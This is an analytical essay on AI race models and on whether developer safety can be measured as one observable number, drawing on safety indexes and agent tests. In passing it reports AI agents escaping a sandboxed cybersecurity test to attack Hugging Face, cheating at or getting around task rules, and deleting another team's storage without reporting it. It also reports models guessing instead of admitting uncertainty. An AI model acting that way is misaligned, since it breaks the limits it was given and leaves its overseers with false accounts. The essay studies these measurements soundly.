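# Whether an AI developer's safety level can be modeled as an observable quantity

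## How race models represent a developer's safety

In AI policy research, a race model is a mathematical model in which several developers compete to reach a powerful technology first and can gain speed by giving up safety. Race models grew out of the patent-race models that economists wrote from the late 1970s on, in which firms spend money to reach an invention before their rivals. The AI versions add the danger that the winner may cause a disaster that ruins the losers too. Researchers use them to study questions such as whether a race becomes more dangerous when more companies join or when the companies know more about each other.

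A race model has to represent how careful a developer is as a quantity. Many modelers use one number per developer, the safety level, which often equals the probability that the developer's system causes no disaster. Some also let rivals see this number and react to it. This matters in practice because a company that would slow down if the others did needs some way to tell whether they have. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), recounts an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he said, "I think so."

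### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

Much of the later work builds on or disputes one short model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an eight-page technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research center at Oxford University. A journal version, *Racing to the precipice*, followed in 2016. In November 2026, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* still cited the model for the point that the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe.

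Suppose n teams are racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability, c, between 0 and a maximum μ, with all values equally likely. Capability represents how fast the team could progress with its talent, money and other resources if it took no precautions. Each team then picks a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins the race.

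The winner's safety level, s, is also the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise, with probability 1 − s, the AI causes a disaster. The losers' precautions don't affect the risk.

The maximum capability μ determines how much recklessness affects a team's chance of winning. If μ is 10, teams' capabilities usually differ by several points, so the one point a team gains by dropping every precaution seldom changes who wins. If μ is 0.1, almost any team can win by being slightly more reckless than the rest.

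Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team doesn't care who wins when e = 0, and regards a rival's safe win as being as bad as a disaster when e = 1. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that e = 0.4 means a team regards a rival's win as 40% as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors leave out enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's win.

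The model predicts that the teams' choices will form an equilibrium, meaning that no team would gain by changing only its own choice. In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues admit that this assumption may seem unusual, but they think it is close to the real situation because organizations know what resources they have but not how hard AI is to build.

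Since the teams are alike and equally ignorant, we can look for an equilibrium in which they all choose the same safety level, s. Each team then wins with probability 1/n. We then consider one team lowering its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

1. Its score goes up by ε, which raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ. With two teams this is easy to see: the cut changes the result only if the rival's capability lies within a band of width ε just above the team's own, and the probability of that is about ε/μ. With more teams the answer comes out the same.
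2. Winning at safety s pays s on average. Losing to a rival with safety s pays (1 − e)s. The difference is es, so the cut brings an expected gain of ε × es/μ.
3. The cut also has a cost. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its AI is now less likely to succeed by ε. The expected cost is ε/n.
4. In equilibrium the gain and the cost must cancel, or the team would want to move. So es/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en).

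When μ is at least en, the formula would give 1 or more, and the teams take full precautions.

For two teams with enmity 1 and μ = 1.5, the equilibrium safety level is s = 1.5/2 = 0.75, and the risk of disaster is 0.25. Each team expects a payoff of 0.375, less than the 0.5 it would expect if both chose full safety. But full safety is not stable, because a team that drops to 0.9 against a rival at 1 wins about 56% of the time and expects 0.508. When both teams are at 0.75, a team that moves down to 0.65 expects 0.367 and one that moves up to 0.85 expects 0.370, both less than the 0.375 from staying put.

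The formula also shows that risk rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them. Increasing the number of teams from two to five lowers safety to 0.3 and raises the risk of disaster to 0.7. If there are only two teams and enmity is halved, both take full precautions and the risk is zero.

### When teams learn about capability

If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team cuts precautions to stay in contention, while a strong one can be careful and still compete. Each team weighs the same gains and losses as before, but now does so given its own capability.

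In the two-team example, suppose safety is a fixed share k of capability, s = kc. More capable rivals are then also more careful, so a team that cuts its safety by ε overtakes any rival whose capability is up to ε/(1 − k) higher. The expected gain from the cut is kc × ε/((1 − k)μ). The expected loss is ε times the chance of winning without it, c/μ. Setting the two equal gives k/(1 − k) = 1, so each team sets its safety at half its capability. The general solution is s = c/(en − e + 1), with a ceiling of 1. The more capable team always wins, and the higher of two random draws between 0 and 1.5 averages 1, so the winner's safety averages 0.5. The risk of disaster is therefore 0.50, twice the risk when teams have no information.

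In the final case, every team's capability is public, and only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. To overtake the leader, the second team has to undercut the leader's safety by more than Δ, so its expected payoff from winning is at most the leader's safety minus Δ. Its expected payoff from staying behind is (1 − e) times the leader's safety, where e is the enmity. The second team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as the leader's safety is at most Δ/e. The leader sets its safety at that level, or at 1 if Δ is at least as large as e. Averaged over all possible gaps, the risk in the example is about 0.52.

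Those averages cover very different races. The table shows the risk of disaster for two pairs of capabilities, still with enmity 1 and μ = 1.5.

| Capabilities of the two teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 1.4 and 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Average over all pairs | 0.25 | 0.50 | about 0.52 |

Making every team's capability public makes a close race much more dangerous and a lopsided one perfectly safe. On average, risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor anyone else's. Armstrong and colleagues call this result surprising and classify it as an information hazard, meaning true information that does harm by spreading. The risks when each team knows its own capability and when all capabilities are public are nearly equal, at 0.50 and 0.52, and their order reverses when enmity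 and μ are low. At e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the risk for two teams is about 0.78 when each knows its own capability and about 0.67 when all capabilities are public.

### Seeing a rival's safety and working it out

In the three cases above, only information about capability varies, and no team learns what precautions another team has taken. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, also varies what rivals know about capability.

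A team in these models can choose its safety level without observing its rival's. In the no-information case, a team chooses 0.75 because it knows that there are two teams, that enmity is 1, that capabilities run up to 1.5, and that its rival is making the same calculation from the same facts. In the public-information case, the leader uses the second team's capability to work out the safety level at which that team would rather lose than undercut it, and chooses that level.

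The team is inferring its rival's safety level from incentives. To observe it, the team would have to find out what the rival has done before making its own choice. If the rival unexpectedly drops to 0.2, a team that could observe this would have a chance to respond, while one relying on inference would stay at 0.75 because nothing in its calculation has changed. It may find out about the drop only when the race is over.

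Inferring a rival's safety also depends on accurate inputs. In the model, every team knows the number of competitors, the enmity and the range of capabilities exactly, and can count on the others to calculate correctly. A company that misjudged how much a rival hated to lose would also misjudge that rival's safety, and nothing in the model would correct the mistake.

The formula s = μ/(en) follows from a single choice that all the teams make at the same time, so it doesn't require them to observe each other's safety. The paper can give a different impression because it suggests that teams might reach the equilibrium by gradually cutting safety in response to each other's cuts, a "ratchet effect" it mentions again in its conclusion. Bova and colleagues tell a similar story, in which one firm's cut encourages its competitors to cut as well. Teams would need to notice each other's cuts for this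 to happen, but the formula doesn't depend on it. Fudenberg and Koh class the model as a static race in which issues of observability "do not arise". This is true of safety but not of capability, which teams can observe in the model's public-information case.

### Four claims in one assumption

"A developer's safety is an observable level" sounds like a single assumption. It contains at least four claims, and any of them can be the one that breaks:

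- A developer's safety is one number.
- The developer sets that number directly.
- The number is fixed, and the developer knows it, from the moment of choice.
- Rivals see the number before they make their own choices.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman represent a team's safety as a single number, s. Raising s lowers the team's score and raises the probability of survival by the same amount. A team in this model can't be careful about one danger and careless about another, and it can't find a way to get the same protection with a smaller loss of score. The usual argument about racing needs a weaker assumption. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) assumes only that investment in responsible development adds less to speed than other available investments would, though it may still add something. A developer's safety could also be fully observable without being reducible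 to a single number. If a company took ten different precautions, controlled them all and published them all, its rivals would see everything and still have no agreed way to say whether it was safer than a company with a different ten.

The assumption that a team directly controls its safety fails in another way. In the model, a team that picks a safety level of 0.75 gets 0.75. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead has a firm divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and the risk follows from that budget. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) removes safety from the firms' control. A safety threshold that everyone can see, and that could stand for the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed rate whatever the firms do. Each firm chooses only how fast to advance its capabilities.

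The claim that safety is fixed and known drew an early objection on the forum LessWrong. In a discussion of the paper under the heading *AI arms race*, one commenter pointed out that each laboratory in the model picks a level of precaution and keeps it until the race ends. The commenter argued that a real laboratory might change its investment in safety radically during the race, and might increase it greatly if its leaders came to believe that their current or near-term work posed an existential risk. For this reason, the commenter doubted the model's result that teams which learn about their own capability make the race more dangerous. The objection did not extend to the separate result about learning other teams' capabilities.

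The commenter's objection is valid. In the private-information case, strong teams are more careful than weak ones, but learning its own capability never makes a team more careful than it was before. In the two-team example, a team that learns its capability is 1.4 lowers its safety level from 0.75 to 0.70, and even a team at the maximum of 1.5 only stays at 0.75. The commenter suggested that a team may instead become frightened, and so more careful, when it sees what its system can do. The model can't represent this reaction because the chance of disaster depends on s alone, so a more capable AI is no more dangerous than a weaker one built with the same precautions. Neither the model nor the comment establishes how often leaders react this way. Armstrong and colleagues partly recognized the problem in a footnote that lists uncertainty about safety levels as a possible refinement, which in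 effect concedes that their teams know their own levels for certain.

Each team in the model directly sets its safety as a single number, which is fixed and known to the team from the start. Other teams never see this number, so only the claim about visibility fails.

### Which race models need visible safety

Whether a race model needs rivals to see safety depends mostly on who moves when.

If all developers choose once and at the same time, none can observe a rival's safety level before choosing its own. The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model is of this type, and Fudenberg and Koh group it with the basic game of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues as static games in which firms make once-and-for-all decisions. Such models can omit observable safety, but they still require each developer to understand its rivals' incentives, which is also a demanding assumption.

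This changes if a developer can make a commitment, which is a choice it makes first and cannot take back, in the hope of changing what its rivals do. A commitment can only change their behavior if they know about it. Armstrong and his co-authors don't study commitments, but changing one rule of their model shows how much visibility matters. In the earlier two-team example, where neither team knows its own or the other's capability, the new rule lets one team bind itself to full safety before the other chooses.

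If the rival sees this commitment, its best reply is to raise its safety level from 0.75 to about 0.90, because it no longer has to cut safety as much to keep up. The careful team then wins about 44% of the time and has an expected payoff of 0.437, compared with 0.375 in the ordinary equilibrium. The risk of disaster falls from 0.25 to about 0.05. If the rival doesn't see the commitment, it stays at 0.75. The risk still falls, to about 0.16, but the careful team's expected payoff is only 0.347, less than in the ordinary equilibrium. So the precautions benefit the careful team only if the rival sees them. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn find that rivals respond in the same direction in their own model. According to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of them work, competitors slow down when one company can convincingly commit to more caution.

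Firms can also make commitments about money instead of safety. Bova and colleagues add a Windfall Clause to the Armstrong model, in which every firm promises to give away part of any enormous profits from the technology. The promise narrows the difference between winning and losing, so it works like a reduction in enmity. Suppose firms with enmity 1 pledge half the prize and regard money going to the chosen causes as 40% as bad as a disaster. Their effective enmity falls to 0.625, and a leader that is 0.3 ahead sets its safety at 0.48 instead of 0.30. For this to work, the firms have to see and believe each other's pledges, but they don't have to see each other's safety precautions.

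In models of reciprocity, developers choose repeatedly, and a developer can follow a conditional strategy, which makes its safety depend on what its rival did before. For instance, *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) includes a strategy of playing safe in the first round and then copying the rival's previous move. A developer using this strategy needs a reasonably prompt and accurate report of its rival's last choice, but doesn't need to see the choice the rival is making now.

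People who play these games seem to use that report. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), paired participants chose between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development each round, and they were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had just done so. This finding should be treated with some caution because it came from exploratory analysis after neither preregistered hypothesis was supported.

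The experiment also makes safety unusually easy to observe. A Safe round moves a player forward by 1 step and an Unsafe round by 1.5, so anyone who sees how far a player moved in a round knows what that player chose. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses the same step sizes for a race between language models. In the Armstrong model, a team that saw only a rival's score could not tell whether the rival was strong and careful or weak and reckless, because both can produce the same score. A capability of 1.2 with safety of 0.9 gives a score of 0.3, and so does a capability of 0.5 with safety of 0.2.

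Fudenberg and Koh's two models also involve reciprocity, but firms observe each other's progress rather than each other's precautions. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm needs to see whether its rival has stopped, and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, it needs to see how advanced its rival's capabilities are.

| Type of model | Examples | What rivals must see |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous choice | Armstrong and colleagues; the basic game of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Nothing about safety |
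| Commitment to safety | The commitment result of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | The committed safety level, before they choose |
| Commitment of profits | Bova and colleagues | The pledge |
| Reciprocity in safety | Han and colleagues; Fernández Domingos and Han | The rival's previous safety choice |
| Reciprocity in speed | Fudenberg and Koh on stopping; Fudenberg and Koh on pacing | Whether the rival has stopped, or how far it has advanced |

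### Why modelers keep the simple number

These modelers defend using a crude number for safety because it lets them study one force at a time, though none of them thinks a real laboratory has a single safety level that can be read directly. After listing several ways to make their model more realistic, Armstrong and colleagues say that the simple version "is enough to gain useful insights". Bova and colleagues think the simplicity of their model suggests that their main conclusions may hold across a wide family of similar models. Han and colleagues give the more practical reason that data on the AI race are hard to get, so theory has to substitute in part for measurement.

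Treating safety as a quantity that slows a team down and improves the odds of survival seems fair for the central lesson of the Armstrong model. The model needs some such quantity to show how two teams that are neither stupid nor malicious can end up in a dangerous race, where each has an expected payoff of 0.375 instead of the 0.5 it would expect from a safe one. For that purpose, it hardly matters whether real safety work is so tidy. The exact figures are less meaningful. The 0.75 is not a forecast, and a gap as small as the one between 0.50 and 0.52 could easily result more from the uniform distribution of capabilities than from anything about AI.

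The defense is much weaker for the assumption that safety is visible. Leaving out the many kinds of precaution, or the ways a laboratory changes its mind, removes detail from the developers, whereas letting rivals see safety gives them an ability that real companies may not have. This assumption can change the result. In the two-team example, the payoff is either 0.347 or 0.437 depending only on whether safety is seen, and the payoff from racing as usual lies between the two.

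## One number for many kinds of safety

A race model with a single safety level per developer treats all of that developer's precautions as one quantity. In a real company they are separate pieces of work, and some can fail while others hold. At a developer of advanced AI, safety covers at least the following:

- Resistance to misuse is how hard it is for a user to get the model's help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by a security startup, gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For chemical weapons it is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.
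- The model's own conduct is what it does when nobody is trying to misuse it. In July 2026, as Faisal reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.
- Security of the model weights is protection against theft. The weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's monitoring.
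- Risk assessment is the work of finding out what a model could do before people rely on it. One method is a controlled trial of how much the model adds to a person's ability to cause serious harm. None of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) ran such a trial on the flagship model that the institute examined.
- Governance settles who can overrule whom. The index's reviewers objected, for example, that OpenAI's leadership can override the company's own Safety Advisory Group.
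- Readiness to stop is whether the developer would really delay or abandon a system that turned out to be too dangerous. Outsiders may get only one chance to observe this, at the moment when stopping costs the most.

These components also depend on each other. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests loses much of its value if someone steals the weights and trains the refusals away. A careful risk assessment achieves little if nobody who reads it has the authority to stop a release.

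### When one number is enough

One number can still represent all these kinds of safety if rivals care only about the total risk of disaster and every developer uses the same optimal mix of them.

The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model satisfies the condition about rivals because it assigns every team a payoff of 0 in a disaster, whether the disaster begins with a stolen AI model or with one that deceives its makers. Real rivals may care more about some kinds of risk than others. A government might tolerate some risk of accidents at a foreign laboratory but not weak security there, because it fears what a thief would do with the AI model.

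The condition about the mix is less obvious, and a small example helps. Suppose a disaster can come about in two ways, each with a probability of 20% if the developer does nothing. Effort v goes into precautions that outsiders can see, such as refusals, which anyone with an account can test. Effort h goes into hidden ones, such as the security of the weights. Each unit of effort removes about 39% of whatever remains of the danger it addresses. Adding the two dangers gives

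risk = 0.2·exp(−v/2) + 0.2·exp(−h/2).

The developer minimizes risk by splitting its effort evenly between the two dangers, because each further unit of effort on the same danger removes less risk than the one before. With T units in total, the lowest risk it can reach is 0.4·exp(−T/4). Four units, two on each danger, give a risk of 14.7%.

If all developers split their effort this way, rivals need only one number. Total effort determines the risk, so rivals who know the risk can work out the total effort and how much speed the developer gave up. They don't have to see all the precautions. If they see v = 2, they can work out that h = 2 and that the risk is 14.7%.

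Without that assumption, they learn much less from v = 2. The risk could be as high as 27.4% if the developer has neglected the hidden danger entirely, or close to 7.4% if it has almost eliminated it. Rivals could also rank two developers wrongly. A developer with v = 5 and h = 0 looks much more careful than one with v = 2 and h = 2, but its risk is higher, at 21.6% compared with 14.7%.

Developers can also have good reasons for choosing different mixes of safety measures. One that publishes its model's weights doesn't need to guard them against theft, and it can't monitor people who run the model on their own computers. It has to put more effort into what the model itself will and won't do.

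Even if rivals knew each developer's exact risk, they couldn't tell how much speed that developer had given up for safety. A developer could reach a risk of about 21.6% with five units of visible precautions alone, or with about 2.5 units split evenly between visible and hidden precautions. The first approach slows the developer about twice as much for the same protection. In the Armstrong model, by contrast, a given safety level always slows a team by the same amount.

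### One score for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, has tried since 2024 to put the safety practices of AI companies on one scale. The Summer 2026 edition of its index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The staff gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026, from company documents, outside tests, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered.

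Seven outside experts then graded the companies. They included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, who co-wrote one of the race models about information mentioned earlier. Each expert graded only the domains within their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator in a domain. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then took an unweighted average of the six domains, on a scale where an A is worth 4, a C 2 and an F 0.

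| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
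| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

"Current harms" covers results on safety benchmarks along with privacy, military work and real incidents. "Existential safety" covers plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities.

The equal weights are a convention. Nobody has shown that a grade point in governance does as much to prevent disaster as a grade point in existential safety. The domains also contain different numbers of indicators, four for existential safety and ten for information sharing, so an indicator in existential safety counts on average two and a half times as much as one in information sharing. Information sharing mostly measures whether outsiders can see a company's precautions, rather than how good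 those precautions are.

We can test how much the weights matter by trying others. The institute publishes only letter grades for the domains, so we convert each letter to the lowest score that earns it. The institute's overall scores suggest that a company gets a letter once it reaches that letter's value, since 2.66 earns a C+ and 0.65 an F. (OpenAI's 2.28 is a C in the scorecard but a C+ in the accompanying text.)

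If current harms count for half of the total and the other five domains for a tenth each, Meta scores 0.91, Z.ai 1.02 and Alibaba Cloud 1.09, so Meta falls from fourth place to sixth. This holds whatever the missing decimals are, because the published overall scores rule out any combination of them that would keep Meta ahead. DeepSeek probably also passes xAI.

Counting only the risk assessment and safety framework grades would move xAI above both Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Those two companies are 0.01 apart in the published ranking. Their letter grades differ only in governance, where Alibaba Cloud does better, so giving that domain slightly more weight could reverse their order.

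The order of the top three is much more stable. Google DeepMind does not have a higher letter grade than OpenAI in any domain, and OpenAI does not have a higher one than Anthropic. OpenAI leads Anthropic in risk assessment by a fraction of a grade, but if the other five domains keep equal weights, it can overtake Anthropic only if risk assessment counts for more than half of the total.

An average also lets a company offset a low grade in one domain with a high grade in another. If a company is only as safe as its weakest domain, its lowest grade is a better guide than its average. By that measure, Anthropic and OpenAI tie at D+, Google DeepMind gets a D, and the other six all get an F, so Meta no longer leads Mistral.

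Reweighting the scores cannot add information the reviewers lacked. The institute says that it cannot assess investment in protecting model weights, because companies rarely disclose it, and that its focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture. It also has trouble distinguishing a company with poor precautions from one that says little about its precautions. So a component of safety is nearly absent from the scores of 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, and a company that did exceptionally well on it would get little credit.

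### How the order changes with the measure

Tests of the models themselves rank the top three in different orders. Gray Swan uses 25 scenarios to measure how often an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, cheats at ordinary work. In one that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

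The testing company Artificial Analysis instead measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer to a factual question. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The rates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon come from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), published three weeks earlier.

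| Developer | Index score, July 2026 (higher is better) | Cheating rate, December 2026 (lower is better) | Guessing rate, autumn 2026 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5) | 50% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 59% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) | 11% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |

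Anthropic leads the index, and Google has by far the lowest guessing rate. OpenAI has the lowest cheating rate but the highest guessing rate.

Guessing at facts is only loosely linked to disaster, since most wrong answers are harmless. But people who rely on a model to report on its own work, or on another model's, need it to flag uncertainty instead of guessing. The Future of Life Institute also includes, in its "current harms" domain, benchmarks of honesty and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy).

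Even the results of a single test need weighting. On a test of factual knowledge, Astra is more accurate than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2, but it guesses more often than not when it doesn't have the answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% in its overall index of model ability, and not guessing a weight of 5%. A hospital worried about confident errors might reverse those weights.

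The index rests on evidence from before June 3, while these models came out in the autumn, so some of the change in order among the top three may reflect what the companies did in between. The cheating rates are also imprecise. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so the order of Anthropic and OpenAI is less certain than the rates of 4.1% and 0.8% suggest.

Another test of cheating reversed that order. Britain's AI safety institute gave older models cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules and counted how often the models tried to get around the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that three OpenAI models cheated in 11.4% to 14.1% of runs, and two Anthropic models in 7.8% and 9.1%. Both sets of results may be right, because the models and tasks were different. A rival would have to decide which kind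 of cheating it cared about before it could put a number on even this one component.

It is also unclear which model should represent a developer. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, the worst result that Faisal lists. That gap is many times larger than the one between Google's best result and OpenAI's. If 90% of Google agents ran on Neon and 10% on Flash, the average rate would be 13.5%, but with an even split it would be 35.4%.

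A race model would count only the system that wins the race, which suggests looking at each company's most capable model. This makes sense if only the strongest system can cause the feared disaster, but an older or weaker model in wide use can also do harm through misuse or accidents with agents. Cheating rates vary even among Google's newest models, with 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor in 4.1%.

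Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reports that Google found a cheating rate of 0% for Carbon in its own tests. Gray Swan's rates for the Gemini 4 models run from 8.0% to 19.5%. Google may have used easier tasks or a narrower definition of cheating, but a rival that saw only Google's figure would get a very different impression from one that saw only Gray Swan's.

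There is also good evidence for using a single number. In the institute's index, each of the top three companies has a better grade than each of the other six in all six domains, so no set of weights can put Meta or any company below it among the top three. Mistral has the lowest grade, or ties for it, in every domain.

Some of this agreement may come from the method. Companies that publish more give reviewers more to reward in every domain, and a reviewer who admires a company's research may be generous about its governance. Gray Swan's tests don't depend on what a company publishes, so their partial agreement with the index is stronger evidence. The seven models with the lowest cheating rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic. xAI got a failing grade in the index, and its Grok 4.7 had the second-highest cheating rate, 50.9%. Models from Z.ai, whose overall grade was a D−, were also among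 the worst, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

So a rough number may be good enough to separate the extremes. Several kinds of evidence suggest that a developer shouldn't treat xAI and Anthropic as equally careful. But Google is an exception, with both the third-best index score and the model that cheated most. Its newest models were also among the strongest against prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or document hijack an agent.

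A single safety number is least reliable for the leading companies, where it matters most in race models. In the Armstrong model, a close race is far more dangerous than a lopsided one when all capabilities are public, and the three companies at the front of the real race are the ones whose safety ranking changes with the measure.

### What happens when only visible safety pays

Rivals, customers and regulators may respond to visible safety anyway, because it is the only safety they can observe. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed a similar problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), in which a worker divides effort among several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, for instance, the teachers may spend more time on what the tests cover and less on encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

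In a simple version of their model, a worker has two tasks, and an hour on either is equally tiring. The employer needs some work on both but can measure only one. Without a bonus, the worker will willingly do a certain amount of work and divide it as the employer likes. If the employer offers a bonus for the measured task, the worker spends every hour on it, because only that task earns extra. The best contract in this case therefore pays a fixed wage and no bonus.

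Race models include this kind of reward. In the earlier example, a team that bound itself to full safety gained only if its rival saw the commitment. Precautions that no rival can see don't earn this reward. They lower the developer's own risk of disaster but don't make anyone else more careful.

The formula for visible and hidden effort shows how much damage this could do.

| Total effort | Visible, v | Hidden, h | Risk of disaster |
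|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 40.0% |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 14.7% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 11.5% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 14.8% |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 21.6% |

Suppose a developer would make four units of safety effort without outside pressure, split evenly between visible and hidden dangers, for a risk of about 15%. Rivals then start to reward visible safety, and the developer raises its total to five units but puts all of them into the visible side. Its risk rises to about 22%. Observers see visible effort rise from two units to five and conclude that the developer has become much safer. More visible effort can never bring the risk below 20%, because it does nothing to reduce the hidden danger.

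A milder reward would do less harm. The table shows that the developer can move one of its two hidden units to the visible side, along with the extra one, and be almost exactly as safe as before. If it moves less than that, the reward makes it safer.

We can also calculate how strong a reward would cause each outcome, if the developer weighs the reward against its own risk of disaster. With five units to spend, it moves effort to visible precautions until the reward for one more visible unit equals the extra risk from one less hidden unit. It reaches the split of four visible units and one hidden unit when the reward per unit is worth as much to it as cutting its risk of disaster by about 4.7 percentage points. At about 9.2 points, it abandons the hidden precautions. So a developer that fears a disaster at its own laboratory needs a strong reward before it neglects hidden precautions, whereas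 a worker with no stake in an unmeasured task needs only a small reward to neglect it.

Holmström and Milgrom's fixed wage is also harder to recommend in a race, because it assumes that people do an adequate amount of work without a bonus. In the Armstrong model, competing teams choose too little safety when left to themselves. In the example, five units of effort spent entirely on visible precautions reduce risk as much as about 2.5 units split evenly. If the developer would have made only one unit of effort on its own, its risk would have been 31.2%, so the 21.6% risk from spending all five units on visible precautions is an improvement. Whether rewarding visible precautions backfires therefore depends on how careful developers would be without the reward, which nobody outside a company can observe.

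The argument also assumes that effort on one kind of safety takes effort away from another, but sometimes the same effort may help both. A tool that a company builds to catch dangerous requests from customers might also help it monitor its own agents, so rewarding the visible use would improve the hidden one too. The assumption seems more plausible for staff time and computing power, which a company can't use in two places at once.

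Testers can make it harder for developers to improve only the visible part of safety. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data. A developer that wants a low cheating rate then has to make its models cheat less in general, or at least in the kinds of situations it expects testers to try. Private tests help only with components that outsiders can test. No benchmark of a released model can measure how well the developer guards the weights or whether the developer's leaders would stop.

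Some findings in the Future of Life Institute's index look like what the multitask argument predicts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got their best grade in information sharing and their worst in existential safety. Meta's whistleblower policy scored reasonably well on paper, but reviewers criticized the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent. One reviewer raised the charge of "safety-washing", promoting a product as safer than its competitors when the differences are marginal for the largest risks.

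None of this proves that rewards for visible safety work drew effort away from other safety work. Companies might have the same uneven grades without those rewards, because publishing a document is easier than finding a way to control a system smarter than its makers. Settling the question would require comparing a company's hidden work before and after outsiders began to reward its visible work, and the records for that are inside the company.

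## Safety staff, spending and computing power as measures of safety

People who can't see a company's safety work often measure its inputs, which are the staff, money or computing power the company gives to safety. Outcome measures count results such as failures, incidents or harm avoided. Inputs come in familiar units, and a company can report them without waiting for something to go wrong.

Inputs also fit the mathematics of race models. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm divides its budget between speed and safety, so the share that goes to safety describes its whole choice. If real companies worked like this, a rival that knew a company's total budget would need only that share to work out how much went to each.

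### From a share of resources to a safer system

A larger share of resources devoted to safety may not indicate a safer system, because the safety budget may be no larger, the budget may pay for work that isn't useful, or the work may not make the system safer.

The share of its resources that a developer gives to safety is a poor guide to how much safety work gets done, although it indicates fairly well how much the developer has slowed itself down. Suppose one developer has 100 units of resources and gives 20% to safety, while another has 1,000 units and gives 5%. The larger developer gives a smaller share but spends 50 units on safety, compared with the smaller developer's 20.

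A safety budget produces useful work only if the right people can use it when they need it. Experiments require both researchers and computer chips, so a shortage of either can hold up the work. Some of the benefit may also go to other companies. When OpenAI set up a new safety team in 2023, it planned to share the results broadly and to help make other companies' models safe. A rival's own budget would not show the protection it gains from applying those results.

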